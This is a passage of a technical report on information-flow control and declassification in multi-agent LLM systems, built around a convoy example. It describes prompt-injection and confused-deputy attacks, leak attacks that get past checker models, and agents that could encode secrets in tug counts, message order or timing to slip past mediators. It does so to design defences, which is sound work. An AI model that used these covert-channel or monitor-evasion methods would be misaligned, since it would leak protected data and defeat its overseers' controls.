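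Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks that keep possible attackers far from sensitive data. Their test is fairly small, with 25 tasks and 104 private items, and hierarchies aren't always safer. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's experiments with two agent frameworks, the hierarchy leaked to added agents more often than the peer-to-peer networks did in LangGraph, but less often in AutoGen. Choosing a network layout is therefore a poor substitute for checking the messages.

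### A recipient check, step by step

Ogundoyin and Ikram built such a check, called RECONS, which intercepts an agent's messages before anyone receives them. Suppose an administrator has listed the convoy's sailing day as a protected value that only US and UK agents may have. The UK agent writes to the Australian agent: "The convoy sails on Tuesday. Thank you for the weather forecast."

1. **Detect the value.** Pattern rules and a program that recognises names, dates and similar items search the message. A language model looks for protected information in other words. One of them flags the sailing day.
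2. **Resolve the recipient.** RECONS reads the address and finds the Australian agent. On channels without an identifiable recipient, such as tool calls, it falls back on a list of fields that the task allows, regardless of who might see them.
3. **Consult the rule.** The rule takes the value, the channel and the recipient into account. If the recipient were another UK agent, the message would pass unchanged.
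4. **Transform the value.** RECONS can encrypt an account number into another number of the same format, or replace a name with a consistent pseudonym. For information that is sensitive because of its meaning, a language model rewrites the passage. If three attempts fail the detector's check, RECONS deletes the passage.
5. **Deliver the rest.** The Australian agent receives the thanks for the forecast without the sailing day.

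The last step is better than blocking the whole message. In the main evaluation, the researchers tested RECONS and other methods on 405 scenarios they had not used to tune RECONS.

| Method | Unauthorised values still exposed | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitiser | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

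The 0.0% in the first row is odd, because a system that removes nothing should keep every authorised value. The difference between 94.1% and 20.5% is also based on only 303 authorised disclosures, concentrated in 10 of the 405 scenarios.

To better measure the effect of the recipient check, the researchers replaced it with one fixed list of allowed fields for every recipient. This list kept 100% of the authorised values and left 29.81% of the unauthorised ones exposed. Checking the recipient reduced exposure by only a further 0.56 percentage points and reduced authorised disclosures by 5.9 points. Most of RECONS's advantage over blanket redaction therefore comes from having a list of allowed fields at all.

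The gain is small because the benchmark has few fields that one agent may see and another may not. Such fields are normal on a network shared by allies. A fixed list would have to allow the sailing day for everyone or forbid it for everyone, including the UK agent.

### Why a detector misses conclusions

RECONS left 10,116 unauthorised values exposed. The detector never flagged 95.5% of them, and RECONS found the other 4.5% but couldn't identify a recipient. The exposure rate was highest, at 55.7% of unauthorised occurrences, for information that was sensitive because of its meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. It was 23.3% for values with a recognisable format.

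Conclusions that agents reach during a run are likely to be even harder to check for. The benchmark's protected values exist before the run starts, so an administrator can write rules for them. Nobody can list "the convoy sails on Tuesday" in advance if the analysis agent is the first to work it out. A language model could check messages for a broader topic, such as ship movements, but it would then flag much of the public port schedule.

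The analysis agent could instead add each new conclusion to the protected list, along with the readers that the agent's context allows. That might work well against accidental over-sharing, but a hijacked agent, or one trying to inform Australia, could leave the conclusion off the list.

Short answers can also leak protected information. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns where another agent asked them to confirm a guess, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. If the Australian agent asks "Is it still Tuesday?", the reply "yes" gives away the sailing day, but a detector that examines only the reply can't catch the leak.

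Rewriting a conclusion can also leave too much information in it. During development, the rewriting model changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", and the detector still classed the result as a disclosure, probably correctly. Changing "Tuesday" to "early next week" would likewise give the crew of an Australian escort ship most of what they needed.

The researchers directly tested whether anyone could infer a protected value from one channel that didn't state it, from two such channels together, or from the combined knowledge of two agents. A language model flagged 550 of the 179,098 cases, and a manual audit rejected every one. This is reassuring for account numbers, which nobody could deduce from ordinary conversation, but it is weaker evidence for a sailing day, which has only seven possible values. The researchers don't claim that inference is impossible.

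### A label on every message

A label check depends only on what the sender has read, so it doesn't need to recognise the conclusion. The table shows how the two approaches would handle messages to the Australian agent from an agent that has read report 2.

| Message | RECONS | Label check |
|---|---|---|
| A line copied from report 2 | Removes it if the detector flags it | Blocks |
| "The convoy sails on Tuesday" | Delivers it unless a rule covers the sailing day | Blocks |
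| "Yes", in reply to "Is it still Tuesday?" | Probably delivers it | Blocks |
| "Thank you for the weather forecast" | Delivers it | Blocks |

The last row shows the over-tainting problem again, and messages spread it from agent to agent. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their simulated agents share tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which return sensitive data. An agent that receives labelled context keeps the label for the rest of the task. The researchers measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that return sensitive data or run under the sensitive label, since a policy might block these.

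With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending messages through a central hub increased this share by about 5 percentage points compared with a network that had all the direct links the task needed. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3, while a fully connected network added almost nothing. Intermediaries increase the share because they pick up the label of everything they forward, even information they don't need. Across the networks tested, usefulness improved strongly with the proportion of possible links present.

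Liu and colleagues advised keeping links sparse, but their agents had no mediator, so distance was the only protection. If a mediator checks every link, a direct link lets two agents communicate without restricting a third. Adding direct links also means there are more to watch. A fully connected network of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Gregory and colleagues also found that giving the sensitive tools to a few agents could reduce the spread, though no arrangement eliminated it.

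An intermediary can avoid picking up a message's label by forwarding the message without opening it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a Haskell system in which a subagent reads untrusted data and returns a labelled message. The main agent passes the message unopened to a sending tool, which checks its contents and recipient. The main agent's label doesn't change. This approach resembles the use of variables in FIDES, except that the subagent can also call tools, subject to the same label checks.

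*APPA* (2026) labels an agent's whole run with a reader set and a trust level. Both can only become more restrictive as the agent takes in data. Before a tool call, *APPA* works out the label the agent would have after receiving the result and checks the call against that label, so the result's restrictions apply before the agent sees it.

A receiving agent also needs to track where each message came from. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes attaching the verified source of each message to its content as a label. The receiving agent carries this label into its context, its memory and anything it derives from the message. The proposal concerns trust, because a message from a verified sender may still contain malicious instructions. A reader set could also be carried this way.

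### Rules about paths

Under mandatory access control, the system imposes rules on every program, regardless of what the program's owner wants. Bell–LaPadula is the classic example. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents with a framework called SEAgent. An administrator gives fixed labels to agents, tools and databases. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the information sent between them. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for a path that matches a forbidden pattern.

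The main multi-agent example for SEAgent is a smart home. The user installs a web search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask another agent to unlock the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart lock agent trusts the request and opens the door. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack. SEAgent stops it with a rule that forbids any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, however many agents are in between.

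A similar rule could forbid any path from report 2 to the tool that sends messages to Australia. It would cover conclusions drawn from the report as well as copies of it, because SEAgent applies the rule based on the path information takes, whatever its wording. If one tool opens both reports, the rule can distinguish them by the file name in the tool's arguments.

Three features make SEAgent less suitable for secrecy. It allows any action that no rule forbids, whereas a guard blocks anything that no rule allows. It also lets a user permanently approve a path that a rule would otherwise flag for confirmation. Finally, it decides only when an agent calls a tool, so a direct message from the UK agent to the Australian agent adds a line to the graph but triggers no check. SEAgent could later stop the Australian agent from using a tool, but that agent would already have the sailing day. To have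 messages checked before delivery, an administrator would have to make messaging a tool.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two prompt-injection benchmarks. There is much less evidence that it protects groups of agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defence on the smart home case and measured speed and task completion on a multi-agent benchmark, but enforced no policies there. They also assume that agents exceed their permissions only when outside input prompts them to, which excludes an agent that forwards a conclusion on its own initiative.

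### The relay case

Suppose the analysis agent is allowed to tell the UK agent that the convoy sails on Tuesday, and does so. The UK agent then writes to the Australian agent, "Keep your patrol boat out of the main channel on Tuesday." The second message doesn't mention a convoy or quote the first.

Let C be the set of agents permitted to read everything in the sender's context, M the reader set on the message, and r the recipient. The mediator should deliver the message only if

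M ⊆ C and r ∈ M.

As in DStar, the message's label may not be looser than the sender's, and the recipient must be a permitted reader. Before the recipient's model receives the text, the mediator on the recipient's side must also replace the recipient's C with C ∩ M.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Analysis agent | UK agent |
| Permitted readers of the sender's context | US, UK | US, UK |
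| Recipient | UK agent | Australian agent |
| Is the recipient a permitted reader? | Yes | No |
| Result | The mediator delivers the message with its label | The mediator blocks the message |

The UK agent may have started with a context that Australia could read, but receiving the first message removed Australia from the set of allowed readers. After that, the UK agent cannot choose a label that includes Australia. In longer relays, each new reader set is likewise a subset of the one before it, so a chain of checked messages can reach only readers whom the first label allowed.

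Detection is harder here because the detector correctly lets the first message through, which leaves the second check as the only protection. RECONS missed 55.7% of disclosures of information that was sensitive because of its meaning. At that rate, if the UK agent refers to the sailing day in three messages and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all three is only about 9%.

How often relays succeed without any check depends on the framework. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's runs of the seven-agent hierarchy where the private value had to pass through an intermediary to reach any added agent, it got there 60.3% of the time in LangGraph but only 2.8% in AutoGen. They suggest that AutoGen's agents had to repeat the value in each message and often failed to, while LangGraph kept earlier information in a shared state that later agents could read. AutoGen's lower rate is a by-product of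 agents losing information, and a more capable model might lose less of it. In LangGraph, there may be no second message to block, so the mediator has to check reads of the shared state.

A mediator could also refuse the first message because the UK agent has a link to Australia. RECONS tested a similar rule, which treated a value as unsafe if its authorised recipient had any path to an unauthorised agent. The rule would have sanitised 14 of the 17 disclosures that should have been allowed. The final design leaves it out because agents often don't use the paths they have. Checking each message when an agent sends it allows far more useful communication.

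That only works if a mediator sees the second message. Suppose the UK agent also has an ordinary email account that no mediator checks. Let U be everyone it can reach through unchecked channels. The first mediator then has to use a stricter test:

{r} ∪ U ⊆ M.

If U includes Australia, the analysis agent is not allowed to tell the UK agent the sailing day. The strict rule was wasteful when every message was checked, but now it is the only safe one. It is better to remove the email account or route its messages through a mediator that applies the same labels.

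The US may not be able to insist on this if Britain owns the network, and it would have to trust the British mediator, as it would with DStar. A guard between the British and Australian networks gives some protection if it refuses messages without a valid label. It can't help if the UK agent gives the information to a British officer, who then passes it to Canberra by telephone. The mediator should at least show the officer the reader set as a marking on the text, so that he knows the set doesn't include Australia.

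The NCSC and its counterparts recommend starting with low-risk tasks, and relaying SECRET conclusions between allied networks is not one. A cautious first deployment would keep the existing guards and limit the UK agent to recipients whose messages a mediator can check.

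## Declassification: deciding which conclusions may be released

A mediator that enforced every label without exception would keep the sailing day secret, but it would also stop the analysis agent from ordering tugs. The order depends on SECRET reports and the port can see it, so any useful order breaks noninterference. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give more familiar examples of releases that strict noninterference would forbid. An employer may want to publish the average of its secret salaries. A seller releases secret information once a buyer has paid for it. Even a login screen that rejects a password reveals to whoever typed it that the password was wrong.

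Declassification allows such exceptions. The difficulty is to release what someone has decided to release without letting anything else out with it.

### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands group proposed declassification rules by whether they govern what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when. A rule that governs only one of these usually leaves a gap.

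| Question | Possible rule for the convoy | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The port may learn how many tugs to keep ready in a week | Who picks the week |
| Who? | Only an authorised US officer may approve a release | How much the officer may approve |
| Where? | Only the release program may lower a label | What the program puts in its messages |
| When? | The sailing day may go out after the convoy has left | Who may receive it |

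Their example of such a gap is a rule that lets a shop log up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase but doesn't specify which four. An attacker who can choose the digits can ask for different ones each time and learn a full 16-digit number in four purchases.

A rule about what to release can be made precise by grouping the possible secrets into classes. The recipient may learn which class the secret belongs to, but nothing that distinguishes two secrets in the same class. Write m ~ n if m and n are in the same class, and let s(m) be what the recipient sees when the secret is m. The rule is then

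m ~ n implies s(m) = s(n).

If the officer allows the port to know only whether the convoy sails before Friday, Monday to Thursday form one class and Friday to Sunday form the other. Everything the port sees must be the same for a Monday sailing as for a Tuesday one.

Checking each released item separately doesn't enforce this rule. *VERONICA* (2020), a paper on proving concurrent programs secure, gives the example of a program that is allowed to reveal a person's day and month of birth but not the year. It releases the day if the person was born after 2000 and the month otherwise. Each release is allowed, but anyone who sees which one arrived learns whether the person was born after 2000. The analysis agent could do the same with two approved messages, sending the tug count first when the convoy sails on Tuesday and the berth number first on other days. A release program can prevent this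 by always sending the same fields in the same order.

Disguising the secret doesn't help much either. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program that releases a hash of a password, a scrambled value that is hard to reverse, and then releases the password itself. One well-known definition of secure release counts this program as secure, provided no other password has the same hash, because in principle the hash already identifies the password. A plain hash of a sailing day identifies the day in practice too. If the agent publishes a hash of "Tuesday", the port can hash all seven days and find the match.

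### Keeping attackers out of the decision

An attacker who can't approve a release may still be able to influence it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, use this short program:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here `z` is secret, and anyone can read `x` and `y`. An attacker who can change `x` controls whether the release happens, and one who can get a different secret copied into `z` controls what is released. Declassification is robust if an attacker can do neither, so an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches it.

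The formal test compares four runs. Let P(s, a) be what the attacker sees when the secret is s and he carries out attack a. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the system is robust if

P(s, a) = P(s′, a) implies P(s, a′) = P(s′, a′)

for all secrets s and s′ and all attacks a and a′. In other words, if one attack can't tell two secrets apart, no other attack can. The designer still has to check that the system releases the right information when nobody interferes, but doesn't have to repeat the check for every possible attack.

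Suppose the release program reads the port schedule to find out which week the port is asking about. If outsiders can edit the schedule, they can request tug numbers for any week and find the convoys. The release isn't robust, even though an officer has approved the program and the tug record has no field for the day. The program could take the week from a trusted source, or someone could endorse the schedule, which Myers and colleagues allow under a weaker property called qualified robustness.

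Robustness doesn't limit how much the system releases. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that under robustness, any leak counts as intended unless an attacker can affect it. A program that sent all of report 2 to the port every morning would pass.

Costa and colleagues describe FIDES's trusted-action rule, used without the recipient check, as a form of robust declassification. The rule keeps outsiders from influencing a release, but it treats the planning model as trustworthy. If the model might pursue a plan of its own, the definition must count it as an attacker, and robustness then requires that it can't affect what is released or whether anything is released. An agent that writes its own paragraphs can't meet that requirement. In the closest practical design, the agent can request a release, but an approved program takes the facts directly from the source reports and an officer decides whether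 to send them.

### How governments classify a conclusion

Governments had to decide how to label conclusions long before AI agents existed. In the US, Executive Order 13526 (2009) defines two ways to classify information. In original classification, an authorized official decides that information needs protection and must be able to identify or describe the damage its release could cause. In derivative classification, someone uses already classified information in a new document and carries over its markings. This includes paraphrasing the information, restating it or generating it in a new form, so rewording doesn't remove the classification.

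A derivative classifier needs training but not original classification authority. He follows the markings on his sources or a classification guide, in which an original classifier has set out how to treat particular subjects. Under such a guide, convoy sailing dates might be SECRET until departure. The mediator does part of this job when it gives the sailing day the join of its sources' labels. Applying a guide is harder to automate, because software has to recognise that a sentence about a dredger is really about a sailing date.

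The order also covers classification by compilation, in which unclassified items become classified in combination. Denning's join gets this case wrong. The combination may be classified only if it reveals a relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal.

If the analysis agent works out the sailing day from three unclassified documents, it has no markings to carry over, and it can't determine the classification unless a guide covers the subject. Under the order, someone without classification authority who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An agent could do the same by holding the message and notifying an official. But the convoy would sail long before the 30 days were up, so a guide that anticipates likely combinations of information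 would be much more useful.

Authority to lower a classification is limited to the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, and anyone with written delegated authority. The officer who runs the analysis agent may not have this authority for report 2, and giving the agent his password wouldn't change that.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Quantitative information flow measures how much a release reveals. A common measure, min-entropy leakage, compares an adversary's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try before and after seeing the release. If x is the secret and y is what the adversary sees, the leakage in bits is

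L = log₂ ( Σ_y max_x p(x, y) / max_x p(x) ).

The bottom of the fraction is the chance of a correct guess beforehand, and the top is the average chance afterwards.

If the convoy is equally likely to sail on any of seven days, an observer who has seen no message has a 1/7 chance of guessing the day. A message that names the day raises that chance to 1, so the leakage is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. When the secrets are equally likely and each one always produces the same output, the leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar worst-case measure that roughly amounts to counting the classes in a release rule.

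Now suppose the port asks, "Does it sail on Tuesday?" A yes identifies the day, and a no leaves six possibilities. The average chance of a correct guess becomes (1/7 × 1) + (6/7 × 1/6) = 2/7, which is twice what it was, so the answer leaks one bit. "Does it sail before Thursday?" also leaks one bit, but its answer always leaves at least three possible days, while the answer to the Tuesday question reveals the exact day one time in seven. An officer might reasonably allow the Thursday question and forbid the Tuesday one, even though both leak one bit.

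Leakage also depends on what the recipient already knows. If a port worker already thinks there is a 50% chance of a Tuesday sailing, any message about the day can leak at most one bit to him, because it can only double his chance of being right. A low score may mean that a message is harmless, or that the recipient needed little more information to work out the secret.

Small leaks also add up. Suppose a secret plan specifies the route, the escort and the cargo, with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally likely combinations. If each yes-or-no answer halves the remaining possibilities, 20 answers identify the plan. The first answer still leaves 524,288 possibilities, so a reviewer who considered it alone would have little reason to object.

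### Testing FIDES's typed outputs

When FIDES restricts the quarantined model's answer to a small type, it records that type in the answer's label. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A bool is yes or no, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A policy can use this order, from bool to string, to allow some declassification or endorsement.

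Costa and colleagues' main example is endorsement. A planner may use a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document when deciding on an important action, because the document can influence that decision by only one bit. This use of the limit is sensible because, although an attacker can still force the wrong answer, he can't fit a bank account number into it.

The limit is much less useful for keeping a conclusion secret:

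| What an agent wants to send | Size | Yes-or-no answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convoy sails this week | 1 bit | 1 |
| The sailing day | 2.8 bits | at most 3 |
| One of 1,048,576 plans | 20 bits | 20 |
| A report of 10,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 80,000 bits | 80,000 |

At one answer a minute, copying the report would take almost eight weeks, while sending the sailing day would take three minutes. With an enum of the days of the week, the sailing day would need only one answer. Compression would shorten the report, but probably not below several thousand bits. A size limit therefore slows bulk copying by a factor of tens of thousands and hardly affects a short conclusion.

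A policy for secrets has to approve particular questions instead of whole types. The answers to "Does the port need an extra berth this week?" and "Does the convoy sail on Tuesday?" both have the type bool, but only one may be fit for release. The mediator also needs to count the answers each recipient has received about the same secret.

### Minimum-Necessary Communication

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, propose such a system for groups of agents. MNC stands for Minimum-Necessary Communication. It selects the least revealing message that will let the recipient do its job, then attaches a contract that limits what the recipient may do with it. A contract for the tug request might look like this:

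| Part of the contract | Value for the tug request |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Book tugs |
| Recipient | Logistics agent |
| Permitted fields | Port, week, number of tugs |
| Lifetime | Until the end of week 41 |
| Permitted onward destinations | The tug company's booking system |
| May the recipient store it in memory? | No |

The application supplies a list of candidate messages, such as a full explanation, a shortened summary, the completed record or a bare "done". MNC discards any candidate that breaks the contract or doesn't give the recipient enough information, then sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. "Minimum" therefore means the lowest-risk acceptable message on the developer's list, which may omit a safer one. A mediator enforces the contract each time an agent forwards, logs, stores or retrieves the message. Anything derived from the message may have a narrower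 contract but not a broader one.

A second version also takes earlier messages into account. Let r(H) be the estimated risk from everything sent so far. The charge for adding message d is

max(0, r(H + d) − r(H)).

MNC rejects d if this charge exceeds a per-message limit or would push the running total over a budget. If no candidate is acceptable, the system can abstain, ask the user, or pass the private part of the work to a trusted broker that returns only the result.

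Xu and colleagues tested MNC on 200 scenarios with each of three small open models. To measure privacy, they trained or prompted five kinds of attacker to guess a protected fact. The last column gives the largest increase in any attacker's accuracy from seeing the agents' internal traffic as well as the public result.

| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
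| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 |
| Rewrite the text, without contracts | 32.5% | 6.3 |
| Send only a short receipt | 52.8% | 3.5 |
| MNC, each message judged separately | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| MNC with history | 47.3% | 2.6 |
| MNC with history and a broker | 37.8% | 1.7 |

Sending only a short receipt protects the secret just as well as basic MNC, so most of the privacy gain comes from the short, fixed form. Contracts matter after delivery. When every method sent the same text, 99.9% of forbidden later uses succeeded under plain rewriting, compared with 0.8% under an ordinary mediator and 0.4% under MNC, so MNC is only slightly better than the mediator. Surprisingly, agents also completed more tasks when they shared less. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and short messages may have been easier for them to use, so this result might not hold for stronger models.

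A separate experiment gives some of the best evidence that harmless facts can together point to a protected one. Agents exchanged related facts of this kind in tasks about purchasing, medical referrals and staffing. Models from three families guessed the protected fact 33 to 67 percentage points more accurately with the internal messages than without them. Redaction and access rules for individual facts only reduced this gain, while MNC's receipts brought it to zero. Ogundoyin and Ikram had found no confirmed case of such inference in their benchmark, but Xu and colleagues designed these tasks to make it possible, as it is with a sailing day.

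Tightening the budget from 1.0 to 0.1 reduced leakage, with the attacker's gain falling from 4.8 to 1.2 points, but it also lowered task completion from 56.7% to 42.1%. At the recommended setting of 0.5, the attacker gained 3.5 points and task completion was 54.8%. These figures don't match the table's row for MNC with history, so it isn't clear how much the budget reduces performance in normal use.

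The budget is only as reliable as its risk estimate, which covers only the messages in its history. Suppose one agent tells the port about the tugs and another mentions the dredger. If each agent has its own ledger, both can stay within budget while the port works out the day. All agents on the SECRET side would need to share one ledger, organised by secret and by recipient, that treats recipients who talk to each other as one.

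### A second model as release checker

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a separate language model, the checker, to decide whether a message may leave. An interceptor written in ordinary code tracks which protected records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write to someone who isn't on a trusted list, the interceptor holds the message and sends the checker only the relevant protected records and the proposed text. The checker answers SAFE or BLOCKED. SAFE is supposed to mean that the text contains nothing derived from the records.

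This reduces over-tainting, because an agent that has read report 2 could still thank the Australians for a weather forecast. Unlike a reviewing model in a guard, the checker can also compare the remark about the dredger with the reports.

The paper tests three attacks that look like ordinary work. In its running example, an agent holds Mark's medical diagnosis and his ex-wife, Emily, wants it. She can ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared page. She can post true and false entries about Mark and ask the agent to delete the false ones, so that only the true ones remain. Or she can email the agent asking it to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

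The next table gives the percentage of sensitive items that leaked. The first defence is a detailed prompt that tells the agent to check identities and get consent. It had held earlier attacks to 3.0% or less.

| Attack | Detailed prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request between email and page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

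(One passage in the paper gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the last attack.)

The deletion attack leaks information through a series of yes-or-no answers. Each entry the agent leaves in place confirms one fact, even though the agent never writes anything sensitive. A policy that freely released Booleans could allow the same leak.

Removing parts of FlowSeal shows how much it depends on the checker. These results are for the shared-page attack:

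| Version | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |

The code ensures that the check runs, and the model makes the system usable. FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality therefore excludes cases where the checker wrongly returns SAFE.

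However, the paper wrongly claims that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model, which would make FIDES vulnerable to the new attacks. In Costa and colleagues' published algorithm, the model only proposes a tool call, and ordinary code checks it against the policy. The paper didn't test the attacks on FIDES either, on the grounds that the purposes differ and FIDES couldn't be fitted into the benchmark. FIDES could still leak information in other ways, through its choice of tool calls or a lenient rule for typed answers.

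FlowSeal also withheld information that it should have released. When the researchers had the data's owner consent to every request, agents using FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences. The researchers attribute this to agents asking for consent less often. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage from the deletion attack was zero with FlowSeal and 34.7% with another defence. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word on the page, so it would have missed facts that were only hinted at.

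The checker also judges each message without the conversation around it, so, like RECONS, it would probably pass a bare "yes" that confirms the convoy's sailing day. The paper acknowledges that someone could split a fact across several messages that each pass. FlowSeal notifies the agent when it blocks a message, and the agent often rewrites the text and tries again. The Australian guidance on guards advises against this kind of feedback. The paper assumes a trustworthy agent and does not test prompt injection.

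*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against using a model as the mediator at all, because nobody can write down exactly which messages it will allow. The paper cites work showing that attacks designed separately for an agent and its guard model can be combined to get past both. This is another reason to let a model block messages but not approve them, as in a cross-domain guard.

### What a human reviewer can judge

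People make the remaining decisions. A reviewer with the right authority can judge whether the port needs the information and whether an earlier approval was meant to cover this case. Reviewers find it much harder to spot a prearranged code or keep track of what others have released to the same port. The mediator can help by displaying the exact text, the sources and their owners, and everything the recipient has already received about the subject. The agent's explanation deserves less weight, because an agent that writes a persuasive reason for a release is influencing the decision, which robust declassification is meant to prevent.

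There is little evidence on how well people do this for agents. Costa and colleagues warn that approval requests can cause confirmation fatigue and expose users to manipulation, but neither they nor Kolluri and colleagues measured the fatigue. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies human weakness as a factor in two of the 11 attacks it analyses. Those cases show that people can fail as a safeguard, but they do not show how quickly a reviewer's attention declines.

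Suppose an organisation's agents send 5,000 messages a day and 10% of them need a release decision. At three minutes each, the 500 decisions take 25 hours, or slightly more than three people working full days. If one request in 500 is improper, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time and would seem reliable until someone discovered a leak. Supervisors could test for this by adding some requests that a careful reviewer should refuse.

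If the number of agents grows tenfold, the same work needs more than 30 reviewers, or reviewers have to make each decision in 18 seconds. That might be long enough to check a tug record, but not to work out what someone at the port would learn from a paragraph about a dredger.

Approving a type of message once takes far less time than approving every message. An officer can spend a day examining the tug record, including what a port could learn from a year of such requests, and the guard can then apply the decision thousands of times. The guard would also repeat any mistake in the approval, so the approval should have an expiry date and a limit on how many requests each port may receive.

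## Covert channels and unchecked paths

A release rule covers only information that passes through the mediator. An agent can also reveal information through a part of the computer not meant to carry messages, or over an ordinary connection that the mediator's designers overlooked. A label doesn't help in either case, because nothing checks it against the recipient.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. In his setting, a customer gives confidential data to a service that someone else wrote. The service needs the data to do its job but must not pass any of it to the service's owner. Wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

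Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels:

| Channel | Lampson's example | In the convoy case |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: the program can write to it and an outsider can read it | The service writes to a file in its owner's directory | The analysis agent saves a note in a folder that the logistics agent can open |
| Legitimate: an output the program is supposed to produce | The service encodes data in its bill | The agent chooses the number of tugs to indicate the day |
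| Covert: something not intended to carry information | The service changes the load on the computer | The agent's work slows a computer that the logistics agent also uses |

The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical", since even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information. He proposed looser rules. A confined program must not keep any information from one call to the next, and it may call only programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined. The customer must also determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, which Lampson called masking. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, so the service could only accept or refuse the job.

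The analysis agent breaks the rule about memory if it keeps notes between jobs, because it could store the sailing day while working for one officer and repeat it to someone else. A release program could mask the tug requests by calculating the number of tugs with a fixed formula and sending one request every Monday morning, even if the number is zero. The agent would then control neither the number nor the timing. But if the convoy's plans changed on a Monday afternoon, the port wouldn't find out for almost a week.

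### Storage channels and timing channels

Lampson used "covert" only for the last row of the table, but later writers usually count storage channels as covert too. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish storage channels from timing channels by what the receiver observes. The receiver in a storage channel gets different responses that each take the same time, while the receiver in a timing channel gets the same response after different delays.

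Lampson's example of a storage channel is a file lock. Many systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another program is reading it. If a SECRET program opens an unclassified file to read it, an unclassified program that tries to write to the file will find it locked. The SECRET program can therefore pass one bit to the unclassified program by opening the file or leaving it closed. Neither program breaks the Bell–LaPadula rules, because the SECRET program reads down and the unclassified program writes at its own level. Lampson's solution was to give the SECRET program a copy of the file when another program tries to write to it, so that the writer never encounters a lock.

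Lampson described a timing channel in which a program varies how heavily it uses the disk. Other programs on the same computer run faster or slower as a result, and one of them can measure the difference. Other activity also affects the computer's speed, so the signal is noisy. However, Lampson noted that error-correcting codes would make the channel reliable however small the effect was, as long as it wasn't zero, though the channel might be very slow.

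Agents create similar channels at a higher level. FIDES does not block the implicit flow of information through an agent's choice of tool call. That choice is a storage channel if an observer with lower clearance can see which tool the agent chose.

### One bit per second

In 1985, the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, commonly known as the Orange Book. It accepted that a multilevel system would contain some slow covert channels, because removing them all could make the system too slow for its legitimate users. Its guideline uses three rates:

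- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed, and the Orange Book considered it wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal normally displayed it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, administrators should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

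The next table applies these rates to the 2.8 bits of the sailing day and to a report of 10,000 characters.

| Rate | Time to leak the sailing day | Time to leak the report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 0.03 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 1 bit per second | 2.8 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 28 seconds | 9 days |

A limit that slows the copying of a report hardly delays the leak of a short conclusion, as with FIDES's typed answers. Keeping the day secret for a week would mean limiting the channel to less than one bit every two and a half days, over 200,000 times slower than the rate the Orange Book accepts.

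Moskowitz and Kang criticised the reliance on capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information over a long period. They described a noiseless channel that takes 1 tick of a clock to send the first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

lim (n → ∞) n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0.

The channel delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error, even though no channel could be safer by the usual measure. Sending three bits, which is enough to identify a sailing day, takes 7 ticks.

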